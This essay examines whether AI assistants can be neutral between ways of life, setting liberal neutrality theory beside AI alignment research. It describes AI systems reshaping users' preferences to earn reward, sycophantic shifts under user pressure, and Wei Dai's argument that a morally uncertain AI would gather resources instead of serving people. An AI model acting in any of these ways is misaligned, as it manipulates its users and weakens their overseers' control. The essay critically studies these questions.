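Raz noticed a similar problem with the neutral state. In a passage that Iwasa quotes, he says a state might be neutral only about each person's chances of living by the ideal they already hold, or also about how likely people are to adopt one ideal rather than another. Raz took the doctrine in the wider sense because its defenders had said little to justify limiting it to the narrower one. Sadurski replied that the wider sense is impossible to achieve and that liberals don't need it.

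Patten has since given a reason for stopping at the first. He bases his argument on people's interest in pursuing the conception of the good they actually have. This works well for the founder and the novice, but much less well for a seven-year-old who does not yet have such a conception.

Schools are therefore the hardest case. Rawls accepted that lessons about rights would lead some children to leave a religious sect that lives apart from wider society. Edenberg, in *Civic Education*, quotes his worry that such lessons might teach children a whole liberal philosophy of life "in effect, though not in intention". Rawls answered that the schooling he proposed has a different aim and requires far less than schooling that promotes individuality or autonomy as an ideal for all of life.

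Amy Gutmann and Eamonn Callan were not convinced. Callan traced the problem to the lesson about the burdens of judgment, which teaches that reasonable people can weigh the same evidence and disagree about God. A child who learns this may hold her parents' faith differently afterwards, whatever the teacher intended. Stephen Macedo accepted that civic education is not neutral in its effects, but thought we should expect only neutrality of justification. Edenberg would drop the lesson that political power is legitimate only if citizens justify it with reasons that all can share. Schools would still teach children to respect other citizens as free and equal and to recognise reasonable disagreement. This makes civic education acceptable to more families, but it keeps the lesson about reasonable disagreement that worried Callan.

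In *Moral Education in the Liberal State*, Ebels-Duggan argues that the state should let reasonable citizens choose the worldview in which their children are educated. This gives parents more influence over what their children come to value, and the state less. That may be fairer to the parents, but someone other than the child still makes the choice.

Ordinary laws also change what people want, but more slowly. A country that closes its shops on Sundays can compensate a shopkeeper for the lost trade, because she already has an ambition that the law hinders. But nobody can identify the people who would have become ambitious shopkeepers if they hadn't grown up with long Sunday lunches, so the country can't compensate them.

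Most defenders of neutrality accept this kind of influence and judge the state by its aims, its reasons or its treatment of people. A company could ask us to judge its assistant in the same way. But nobody pays teachers according to how easy their pupils are to please as adults, whereas training an AI to earn approval strengthens whatever behaviour earns it, including changing the person who gives it. The AI can learn to do this even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

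### A model of changing wishes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematical form. Engineers usually train an AI to maximise one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" the person might be in. A cognitive state, written θ, includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model has five parts:

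1. the situations that can arise, written s;
2. the person's possible cognitive states;
3. the actions the AI can take, written a;
4. the chances that an action in a given situation and cognitive state will lead to each possible next situation and next cognitive state;
5. the reward R_θ(s, a, s′), which is how a person in state θ scores an action that turns situation s into situation s′.

In the fourth part, the AI can change the person, and in the fifth, two versions of that person can score the same action differently. If one course of action is best by every standard the person could come to have, there is no difficulty. Otherwise the case is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which version's standard counts.

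In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores an exposure at –100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at 100. Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores at the time of each exposure. The total is –100 after the first exposure, zero after the second and positive from the third on, so the system converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over a long period have roughly this goal, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

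### The father's two futures

Suppose the father's assistant can either leave his ideals alone or make him more ambitious, perhaps by praising his reports and mentioning colleagues who have been promoted. The scores below are invented, and each stands for a year of his life.

| | By his present standard | By the ambitious standard he would acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Leave his ideals alone | 6 | 6 |
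| Cultivate ambition | 2 | 10 |

The assistant can't choose between these by following the rule "do what he wants." His present standard favors leaving him alone, by 6 to 2, and the ambitious standard favors making him ambitious, by 10 to 6. Averaging the two standards doesn't help, because both options average 6. If we let each future father judge his own life, the contented one gives his a 6 and the ambitious one gives his a 10, so ambition scores higher. The ambitious father would be sincere in that judgment, and he might thank the assistant.

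Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose standard counts. Applied to the father, on the assumption that he would have stayed contented without an assistant, they give these results:

| Whose standard counts | What the assistant does | The main risk |
|---|---|---|
| His at the start | Leaves him alone | It holds him to wishes he would have outgrown |
| His at the end | Cultivates ambition | It gains from any influence that leaves him pleased |
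| His at each moment, added up | Cultivates ambition if it plans far enough ahead | It gains from influence that pays off later |
| His at this moment, with no thought for later | Leaves him alone | It overlooks slow harm |
| The one he would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | It can't help him do better than that |
| His at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how his standards develop | Leaves him alone | It can do very little |
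| One that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | They have to take a moral position |
| Every one he could come to have | Leaves him alone | A single objection blocks a good change |

The result in the third row depends on how many years are counted. If making him ambitious takes a year, the assistant scores 2 in that year and 10 in each later year, compared with 6 every year if it leaves him alone. After two years both totals are 12, and after three, making him ambitious gives 22 and leaving him alone gives 18. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two standards and an irreversible change. They show that if the person's long-run average score is sufficiently higher after the change, an assistant that adds up each moment's score and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

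Engineers could make the assistant plan less far ahead, but a system that optimizes only for immediate results will choose a misleading headline that gets a click today, even though it loses the reader's trust next month. YouTube experimented with longer planning partly to avoid such headlines.

Going by the person's standard at the start can do harm, though it may seem the safest choice. Suppose that Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot, currently approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his starting standard will encourage them, even if he would soon have questioned them himself. Serving the starting standard can also change people in ways they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even at the cost of his happiness. His assistant pushes him into poetry, and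 he finds that he can't bear it. The assistant keeps pushing because the man he used to be would have wanted it to.

The last row of the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The assistant may influence someone only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to have. It then picks an option that it cannot improve by one standard without making it worse by another. This protects the father, since ambition scores 2 by his present standard and being left alone scores 6. But the same four numbers could describe him five years ago, when he worked until nine every night and an assistant might have taught him to want less. The proposal would have ruled that out too, although he is now glad of the change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where the influence can look desirable if the story changes and the mathematics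 stays the same. People who approve of one change in the father and not the other are relying on something the scores leave out, possibly a view about which life is better.

Some of the eight choices also assume that scores from different standards are comparable. Suppose the ambitious father just uses bigger numbers, and we halve all his scores. He would then score his own life at 5, and his standard at the end would imply that the assistant should leave him alone, even though nothing about either life has changed. Going by his starting standard avoids this problem, because it compares only scores that the same man would give.

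Someone might object that "what he wants" plainly means what he wants now. Christiano's aligned assistant is trying to do what its operator wants, so it would be unlikely to plan to replace the operator's wishes. The father may also already want not to become ambitious. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions cannot directly score a change from one standard to another. Adding such scores would settle the matter for a father with a firm view of what he hopes to want in five years. Most people have probably never considered what they hope to want, and in their case the designers still have to choose.

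### Flattery

Carroll and colleagues think that training a language model on people's ratings resembles judging it by the preferences people end up with, because raters judge each answer after it has influenced them. A model can therefore score well by winning raters over with flattery, by sounding authoritative or by leaving out information.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, describe the result as an assistant that agrees with whoever is talking to it. They cite findings by Sharma and colleagues that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't, and that automated raters trained on people's choices do too. They also cite a mathematical analysis by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia in which training a model to score well with such a rater makes the model even more agreeable.

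Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a sample of 198) and OpenAI's GPT-4o (a sample of 100) on questions about disputed values. They examined whether a model that changed its position had been given a reason, such as new evidence, or only pressure, such as a user's annoyance. Both models tended to move towards the user's view, and both scored low on the quality of their reasons for moving. The samples are small and newer models may behave differently, but the result fits the explanation from training.

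The experiment measured what the models did, not whether anyone's ideals changed. Flattery might even keep people as they are. If the assistant tells the founder that growth is wise and the novice that obedience is, both may become surer of what they already thought. The father wavers, so the assistant may agree with him on a bad evening that he should have taken the promotion, then agree again the next morning when he has changed his mind. He learns nothing from asking it, though it doesn't push him in either direction.

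An assistant that flattered everybody equally would pass a crude test of equal treatment, but Vishwarupe and colleagues object that it would never offer anyone real resistance. They want an assistant to acknowledge the limits of any view it expresses, to point out where the user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and to change its position only for good reasons. Pointing out those conflicts is not neutral between ways of life. The novice, for example, would probably not want to be reminded every evening that reasonable people reject obedience. Changing position only for good reasons is easier to defend to everyone. If the novice asks whether the assistant agrees with her, it should not change its answer because she sounds cross. Even so, someone has to decide which reasons are good, and Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that their own scoring depends on whose idea of a principled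 change it uses.

The experiment with Indian and American writers found an influence only on users' writing. Researchers could test whether an assistant changes ideals by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a large group of fathers and questioning all of them five years later. This would measure the assistant's influence against having no assistant, which is only one possible baseline.

### Influence compared with what?

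Suppose the father has a 60 per cent chance of still being contented in five years if he uses the assistant. Without it, the chance would be 70 per cent. If he took his questions to an average careers adviser, it would be 50 per cent, and if he thought them over alone for an hour every Sunday, 85 per cent. So the assistant has lowered his chance of meeting his ideal by 10 points, raised it by 10, or lowered it by 25, depending on the baseline.

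Carroll and colleagues use the first baseline. In their model, an AI influences people if their standards develop differently than they would have with an AI that did nothing. They grant that this baseline is hard to define in practice. Switching off only the father's assistant leaves his colleagues using theirs and his boss expecting replies at midnight. Switching off everyone's assistant gives a different world and probably a different number. Neither world is neutral, since both contain advertisers and ambitious relatives. An assistant that left people exactly as they would have been without it would preserve whatever influence the advertisers and relatives already had.

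One advantage of comparing the assistant with an average adviser is that people already accept advice from one another. But the average adviser's advice reflects what most people think. If most advisers would tell the novice to keep her job and visit the convent at weekends, an assistant that told her the same would count as having no influence on her, even if it talked her out of taking her vows.

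The user's own reflection seems a fairer baseline because it is the user's, but someone still has to decide which reflection counts. The father may reach one conclusion on the train after a bad meeting and another on holiday. This baseline also assumes the independence that the novice is trying to give up.

According to Iwasa, Raz concluded from such cases that there are always different baselines for judging whether the state is neutral, that they lead to conflicting judgments, and that there are no rational grounds to prefer one to another. This seems too strong. If the father complains that the company flattered him into ambition, the obvious comparison is with an assistant that gave him the same information without the flattery. We choose that baseline because we think the company should be honest with him, just as most people would measure the convent's new windows against the time before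 the refuse lorries came. This is a moral judgment, but it is about what people owe one another, and the founder, the novice and the father could all accept it. It doesn't tell us which baseline to use when the influence is honest, though. The founder may want a bigger firm simply because he has 16 more hours a week to run one.

### People who want to want something else

Some people ask an assistant to change them. Suppose the founder finds opera dull but suspects that those who love it are right, and wants to love it too. By her present standard, an evening at work scores 6 and an evening at *The Magic Flute* scores 2. By the standard she hopes to acquire, work still scores 6 but the opera scores 10. These scores are the same as the father's, and judged strictly by her present standard, she should spend the evening at work. But she has asked to change and he has not, which seems a good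 reason to help her change and not to try to change him.

The philosopher Agnes Callard calls such people aspirants. They act for reasons they can't yet fully grasp, and they need other people's help to grasp them, though a teacher can't simply give a student a love of music. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) applies her account to personal AI advisers. He imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of her as she hopes to be, and gives whatever advice is most likely to narrow the gap. It must be able to revise both models, because people's hopes change too.

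This leads to what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. Halfway through her second opera, the founder messages her adviser that she doesn't care about opera after all. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to her original aim, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever aim she has now. Lang sees three possible explanations: the adviser misunderstood the founder from the start, she has really changed her mind, or she is making excuses because the second act is long. If the founder is honest and knows herself well, the first two are fairly easy to tell apart, since she will say either that she never wanted this or that she no longer does. Excuses are harder to detect because they sound like a change of mind.

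Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other. The adviser might ask what she felt during the first act, and whether other things she now enjoys once seemed like too much trouble. By default, the adviser supports the view she reached by deliberating, but she can persuade it otherwise. A sudden, large change needs more explanation than a small one. The adviser cannot overrule her, though it may decline to update its picture of her until she gives it reasons. It must also allow for cases in which the considered view is mistaken. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and an adviser that held him to that belief would have sent Jim back.

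This works better in the opera example than in the convent example. If the novice suddenly asks for a train timetable so she can leave, her request reflects the kind of abrupt, important change that Lang's adviser is supposed to question. But the adviser should give her the timetable first, because otherwise its questions would delay her much as her order's attempts to persuade her would.

The adviser may also create the ideals it attributes to its user. Lang cites evidence that people tend to give machines more authority than they deserve. If the father's adviser tells him that he is really an ambitious man, he may believe it and start to act like one. Lang recommends that advisers use cautious, factual language unless a user chooses otherwise. He adds that advertisers and politicians already influence people without their consent, whereas a user at least agrees to have an adviser. But he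 concedes that a personalised adviser's behaviour may be hard to predict, so the father can't be sure what he is agreeing to.

Lang claims only a "qualified" neutrality for this design. The adviser does not start with a moral theory, and it can work for a utilitarian or a Calvinist. But it needs some theory to distinguish a real change of values from weakness, and it can't take that from the user as well. If it did, the user could revise the theory, and the adviser would have to use the old theory to approve a new one under which the old one had no authority to approve it.

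A user also cannot coherently ask such an adviser to become her dictator and disregard her own perspective. If the novice's order offered her an assistant that she had to obey as she obeys her superior, Lang's design would rule it out, even though she aspires to obedience. She could still have an adviser that helped her obey a human being, but it would keep asking for her own reasons.

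## Can a neutral assistant be justified on neutral grounds?

Like the designer of Lang's adviser, any company that builds an assistant has to make some choices that its users can't make for it. The company could still try to justify building an obedient assistant on neutral grounds. But perhaps it owes nobody a neutral justification, since the liberals who demand one were writing about governments.

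### Prayers, taxes and an assistant that won't buy meat

Their demand applies mainly to coercion. Thomas Nagel (1987), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, says he can't really complain if someone prays for his soul, even if he would rather have a subscription to *Playboy*, but he can complain if they force him to attend church or pay for its upkeep. By this standard, a company may sell an assistant that praises ambition, as long as the father can ignore the praise or cancel his subscription to the assistant.

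Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask when building values into an assistant could coerce its user. One of their examples is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. It restricts what its user can do, even though it doesn't order her to become a vegetarian, and the people who chose the rule are responsible for that restriction. Whether they are coercing her depends on her alternatives. If she can easily use another assistant or buy the meat herself, they coerce her no more than a vegan supermarket does. If the assistant has become the standard way to shop and is very hard to avoid, they may be coercing her.

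If the father's assistant won't write a letter declining the promotion, he can write it himself or try a rival's product. But if his employer accepts letters only through that one assistant, he has no alternative, and the assistant's values matter much more. A choice of ten assistants helps him only if they differ, which is why Steingrüber and Baum want safeguards against AI systems that are too uniform as well as against monopolies.

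This argument counts much more against assistants that refuse than against those that obey. An assistant that writes whatever letter the father asks for doesn't restrict him at all. It may help users coerce other people, such as the couple in the landlord's top flat, but the couple can object that the landlord is violating their rights. They don't need a theory of neutrality between ways of life to make that objection.

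The liberals' other reasons for neutrality depend on special features of the state. Rawls's argument about legitimacy assumes that political power belongs to all citizens jointly, whereas an assistant belongs to a company. Dworkin thought a government owed equal concern to everyone it governed. A publisher of business guides doesn't govern anyone, and it doesn't wrong the novice by publishing nothing about obedience. If an assistant is just another private service, its makers may give it whatever character they like, within the law.

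### When AI becomes part of the basic structure

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems are more than private services. He starts from Rawls's idea of the basic structure of society, which is the way major institutions, such as the constitution, property and the economy, together assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation. Rawls applied his principles of justice to this structure and left people freer outside it. Gabriel points out that AI now helps run parts of the structure. Courts use risk scores when deciding on bail, and welfare offices and banks use algorithms to decide who gets support or a loan.

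These systems can change the people they assess. Gabriel quotes the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who contrasts credit scoring with an engineer's study of a bridge, which doesn't change the bridge. Suppose a bank labels a borrower risky and charges her 9 per cent interest instead of 5 on a £10,000 loan. The extra £400 a year makes her more likely to default, as the bank predicted.

Gabriel takes from Rawls two grounds for applying principles of justice to a practice. One is that the practice affects "background justice". Many transactions that each look fair can add up to so much inequality that poor people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer, and some institutions have to prevent this. The other ground is that the practice has profound effects on people's chances in life. He thinks both grounds now apply to AI systems used for welfare, credit and bail, so anyone who uses them there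 needs a public justification, and a company's private goals are not enough.

Gabriel is less sure about other systems and calls the case for including them "somewhat inconclusive". He thinks many have profound effects, since search engines influence what people believe, and recommendation systems can shape people's desires while learning to "give us what we want". But it is less clear that these systems affect background justice. He was writing a few months before ChatGPT appeared. An assistant that the father had to use for his job, his bank and his children's school would be a stronger candidate than a search engine was in 2022.

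The same model can also be used in both ways. The founder might ask it for a sales plan while the local council uses it to rank 400 families for 30 flats. The council owes those families a public justification, but that doesn't mean the founder owes one to her competitors.

Defenders of private services can reply that freedom includes the freedom to make things with a character of their own. A newspaper may be Catholic, and a convent may commission an assistant that praises obedience. Gabriel notes that Rawls left the media out of the basic structure, although justice still limits how they may operate. He also considers the objection that demanding public justification too widely would leave little room for private experiments. He answers that people are freer when society regulates whatever could interfere with their freedom, so the demand protects them against unjust imposition. This answer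 is good for an assistant that people can't avoid, but much weaker for the convent's assistant if all 40 of its users chose it.

Most people don't use a convent's assistant, and a few companies set the defaults for very many users. Suppose an assistant has 200 million users and 95 per cent of them never change its settings. If its default advice leads one in a thousand of those 190 million people to choose work over family, it has changed 190,000 lives without forcing anyone. Gabriel cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who thought that citizens have a right to be consulted about a technology with a large enough impact. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't give them a right to neutrality, because most of them might want an assistant that tells everyone to ring a friend on Sundays.

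The reasons for state neutrality apply fully to some uses of AI but only partly to a popular assistant. A company with 200 million users might still want to justify its assistant's neutrality with reasons that the founder, the novice and their neighbours could all accept. Such companies usually cite safety, autonomy and doubt about moral truth.

### Safety

Christiano's main reason for intent alignment, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe, looks like one that people with any morality could accept.

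An impartial consequentialist might still reject it. She judges actions only by their results and counts everyone's welfare equally, including that of animals and perhaps AIs. She agrees that human extinction would be terrible. But she accepts Barnett's prediction that people will mostly use obedient AI to increase their own consumption, and she would prefer an AI that aimed at everyone's welfare. In the table, which uses invented numbers, she and the founder agree about the risks and both score a catastrophe at 0.

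| | Risk of catastrophe | Her score if it is avoided | Her expected score | The founder's score if it is avoided | The founder's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | 5% | 20 | 19 | 90 | 85.5 |
| AI that aims at everyone's welfare | 15% | 60 | 51 | 95 | 80.75 |

The founder chooses the obedient AI because it is safer. The consequentialist chooses the other one, although it is three times as likely to end in disaster, because she expects so little good from the obedient one. They agree about the facts and about how bad a catastrophe would be, but they disagree about how good a world of contented consumers would be, which is a moral question.

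They would agree if the second kind of AI were dangerous enough. At a 70 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would score only 18 for the consequentialist, and she would choose obedience too. People who stress urgency can argue that the risk is that high now, because nobody knows how to specify everyone's welfare and a mistake might be permanent. This argument is probably the closest to a neutral reason for obedience, but it depends on an estimate that nobody can check, and it would no longer persuade the consequentialist if the risk fell below about 68 per cent.

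### Autonomy and common ground

OpenAI also appeals to human autonomy, which the novice may value less than OpenAI does. Liberals have argued over the same problem. Charles Larmore thinks John Stuart Mill defended neutral principles on grounds that weren't neutral. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* explains that Mill relied on the value of individuality, which Larmore considers "far from uncontroversial".

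Larmore (1999), in *The Moral Basis of Political Liberalism*, makes a similar complaint about Locke and Kant. All three philosophers held that a way of life is truly valuable only if people choose it, or would choose it, after stepping back to reflect. Since the Romantic movement, Larmore says, many reasonable people have doubted this. They think some goods are available only to people who don't regard their commitments as choices. The novice, who never saw God as one option among several, is such a person.

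Larmore's alternative is to retreat to common ground. As Young (2002) describes it in *Illusions of Difference?*, people who disagree should fall back on beliefs they still share, and use those beliefs either to settle the dispute or to find a solution that avoids it. The founder and the novice may never agree on whether an assistant should encourage independence, but they might both think that it shouldn't lie to them and that they should be able to switch it off. They could then accept an assistant that meets both conditions and doesn't bring up independence unless someone asks.

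Someone strong enough to get her way by force may wonder why she should bother with common ground. Larmore's answer is respect for persons. People can think and act for reasons, and a government that relies on threats alone treats that ability merely as a way to make them comply. If it respects them, it must be able to justify its rules to them. Larmore thinks respect is why people look for common ground, not a principle they discover there. He therefore admits that his neutrality has a moral basis and will appeal only to people committed to respect. They need not be individualists, since someone can revere tradition and still think that rules backed by force require a justification.

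Larmore's principle gives a company little support for making its assistant obedient, because it covers only rules that someone enforces. He thinks people may judge one another by moral standards that the other person rejects, so long as they don't impose them. An assistant that told the father he was wasting his talent would be tiresome, but it wouldn't violate the principle as long as he could easily stop using it. A broader idea of respect would rule out lying to him, and perhaps nagging him, but an assistant can refuse his request honestly and politely.

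The company could drop the appeal to autonomy and say that it is good for people to get what they want. Nagel rejects this proposal in politics because he thinks that giving weight to every preference, whatever it is for, means adopting a particular view of the good, which belongs to a form of utilitarianism. A person who is asked how he would like to be stopped from doing what he wants can reasonably reply that it depends on what he wants and why, as the bus driver who wants to give up gambling probably would on a Saturday.

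### Does neutrality defeat itself?

If even Larmore's neutrality has a moral basis that some people reject, it may fail its own test. The objection runs:

1. According to political liberals, the state may use force only on grounds that everyone can reasonably accept.
2. This requirement is itself a moral principle.
3. Some people can reasonably reject it.
4. So a state that uses force to uphold the requirement violates it.

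Nagel asks why liberals who do this aren't as partial to their own values as someone who imposes a state religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* calls this the "self-refutation objection".

Larmore can avoid the contradiction because he holds that the principle of respect applies to citizens whether or not they have agreed to it. But this leaves him with nothing further to say to somebody who doesn't care about respect. Bespalov (2021), in *Against Public Reason's Alleged Self-Defeat*, tries to show that this problem is small. He argues that people who think it wrong to impose their morality on others through the state accept the liberal requirement and treat politics as competition, while everyone else treats politics as war. This may be true of zealots, but it seems unfair to Raz. His state taxes casinos and supports theatres without locking anyone up,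 and its citizens could argue about the theatres for years without treating politics as war.

This objection is weaker against a company than against a liberal state, because a company doesn't have to claim that its rules are legitimate only if all its users can accept them. It can say that it prefers to sell an obedient assistant and that users who don't like it can go elsewhere, but then it is no longer justifying the assistant on neutral grounds.

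Letting the public choose the assistant's values doesn't avoid the problem either. Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue that the leading alignment methods can't make an AI's morally controversial answers politically legitimate, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a notice from the research group MINT. One of these methods trains a model on many people's judgements. Steingrüber and Baum reply that such methods only put values into a model, and that experts or voters could choose the values beforehand. But a vote needs rules, such as counting each person's vote equally, and they point out that some of the people affected might reasonably reject these rules too. A nun who thinks her superior should decide for the whole convent could object to voting at all.

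In his doctoral thesis, Brian Feltham argues more generally that neutrality can't be a guiding ideal, because people need other values to decide when and how to be neutral. That seems true of the company. Before it can be neutral, it has to decide whether to consult nuns individually or through their order, and whether to include people who will never use the assistant.

### Why doubt does not lead to deference

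The third reason for obedience is that nobody knows which morality is true. An AI shouldn't act on a moral view that may be mistaken, so it should do what its principal wants.

Liberals have mostly avoided this kind of argument. Dworkin thought people should be free to choose their own ideals because the choice matters so much, but a thorough sceptic would deny that it matters. Young explains that Rawls and Larmore thought scepticism about the good couldn't unite reasonable people, because they disagree about scepticism too. Larmore (2005), in *Respect for Persons*, also says people should give up a belief only when they have positive reasons to think it false, not merely because they would have believed something else if history had gone differently.

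C. S. Lewis would have rejected doubt as a foundation. In an essay on Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, Joe Carlsmith describes Lewis's fear of future "conditioners", a small group with the power to decide what all later generations will value. Lewis compared good teachers to old birds who teach young ones to fly, and the conditioners to poultry-keepers, who shape the birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. The teachers, unlike the conditioners, believed in a moral law that bound them as well as their pupils. Lewis thought that without such a law, all rule was tyranny and all obedience was slavery. If an AI obeyed on the grounds that nothing is really right or wrong, he would presumably have seen it as an instrument of somebody's will. Carlsmith thinks Lewis was wrong about a lot, but he takes the possibility of objective moral truth seriously and wants people to be able to notice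 such truth if it exists.

Even people who share this doubt need a further premise to conclude that an AI should obey its user. Ian Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, sets out George Sher's version of this objection. If nobody can know any moral claim, it doesn't follow that the state should ignore claims about the good. That conclusion also requires the premise that the state should not act on what nobody can know, which is another moral claim. The doubt also covers too much. If nobody knows whether prayer is better than profit, perhaps nobody knows whether eviction is wrong either, and an AI that relied on this doubt would have no reason to refuse the landlord.

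Carroll thinks a sceptic might be able to justify neutrality using only facts about what people want and how they can get it. He imagines rational people without shared values bargaining over how to live together, and argues that they would insist on a neutral state. But they would want neutrality of effect, which most liberals have given up, and he admits that their bargaining might never reach a stable result. Such people might reject an assistant that saves the founder 16 hours a week and the novice one hour.

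The argument for obedience also assumes that an AI that doesn't act on its own moral view must act on its principal's wishes. It could instead do nothing, or weigh up the moral views that might be true. Steingrüber and Baum describe one such rule, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend. Suppose a farmer asks an AI to make his pig farm more efficient. The AI thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that pigs' suffering matters little, in which case helping scores 10, and a 30 per cent chance that it matters as much as a person's, in which case helping scores –100. The expected score is 7 minus 30, or –23, so the AI should refuse. If the chances were 95 and 5 per cent, the expected score would be 4.5 and it should help. Under this rule, whether an uncertain AI should obey depends on the odds and the stakes.

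Wei Dai, who doubted that everyone would find alignment useful, went further in 2025 and used moral doubt as an argument against deference. In outline:

1. Nobody has settled what values are or whether there are moral truths, so a philosophically competent AI would be uncertain about this.
2. Some of the plausible answers conflict with serving human intentions. If there are objective moral truths, for instance, the AI should probably follow them when people want something else.
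3. So the AI could not be sure that serving people's intentions is right.
4. An agent with such doubts should keep its options open, by gathering resources that would be useful on any moral view and by avoiding moral catastrophes in the meantime.
5. So a competent AI would apparently do this instead of simply serving people.

Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can affect its motives, and he fears that training it to be aligned could therefore damage its philosophy. It might become convinced that there are no moral truths, because that belief is the easiest to reconcile with unquestioning service, or it might learn to hide its doubts. A commenter suggested dividing the work among several systems. One would do philosophy, another would plan on people's behalf, and others would only follow instructions. This might help, but someone would still have to decide what the planning system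 should do if the philosophical one concludes that its users are wrong.

The fourth step is the weakest. An AI that doubts its own morality also has reason to doubt its judgement about how to use vast resources, and if it gathered them and was mistaken, it could cause the catastrophe it was trying to avoid. This gives it a good reason to let people check it and switch it off, but not to do whatever they ask. For example, it could accept being switched off at any time and still refuse to write the landlord's letter.

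### A consensus or a truce?

Perhaps an overlapping consensus of the kind Rawls hoped for would be enough, without a single neutral reason. People might agree, each for their own moral reasons, that AI should obey human intentions for now, within limits that protect people such as the couple in the top flat.

| Who | Why they might accept obedient AI for now | When they might stop |
|---|---|---|
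| The founder | Adults should run their own lives | Probably never |
| The novice | Only God and her superior should direct her, and a machine is neither | If obedient machines left her order with no recruits |
| The consequentialist | An AI that aimed at everyone's welfare would be too dangerous | When the danger falls far enough |
| A believer in moral truth | People can recognise it, and nobody has shown that machines can | When a machine shows that it can |

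Each of them has a moral reason to agree, so their agreement is more than "a mere modus vivendi", which is Rawls's term in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* for an agreement based on interests alone. But a consensus also has to survive a change in the balance of power, and the consequentialist might not keep to this agreement if power shifted her way. Suppose her organisation builds an AI that aims at everyone's welfare, thinks it fairly safe, and could release it tomorrow without asking anyone. She is part of a consensus if she waits because the others have not agreed, but the arrangement is only a modus vivendi if she waits just because she fears what they would do to her.

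A temporary arrangement isn't necessarily a truce, since people can sincerely agree to a constitution that allows amendments, provided they also agree on who may amend it. People who propose that AI obey human intentions "for now" usually don't specify who may later change that rule. Obedient AI also gives the most power to whoever has the most AI. If the founder ends up with 10,000 AI agents and the novice's order with one, the founder will have little reason to reopen the agreement, and the order will have little power to make her.

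Another question is who is harmed while people wait to agree. Michael Sandel, reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, recalled the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the national government to take no position on whether slavery was wrong and to let the settlers of each territory decide. Lincoln answered that this made sense only to someone who didn't think slavery was a great evil. The consequentialist could make the same objection to an agreement under which AI helps to run pig farms until everyone has decided how pigs should be treated. Rawls can reply to Sandel that his principles already condemn slavery because it denies people the standing of free and equal citizens, but he can't give the consequentialist that reply because pigs are not citizens.
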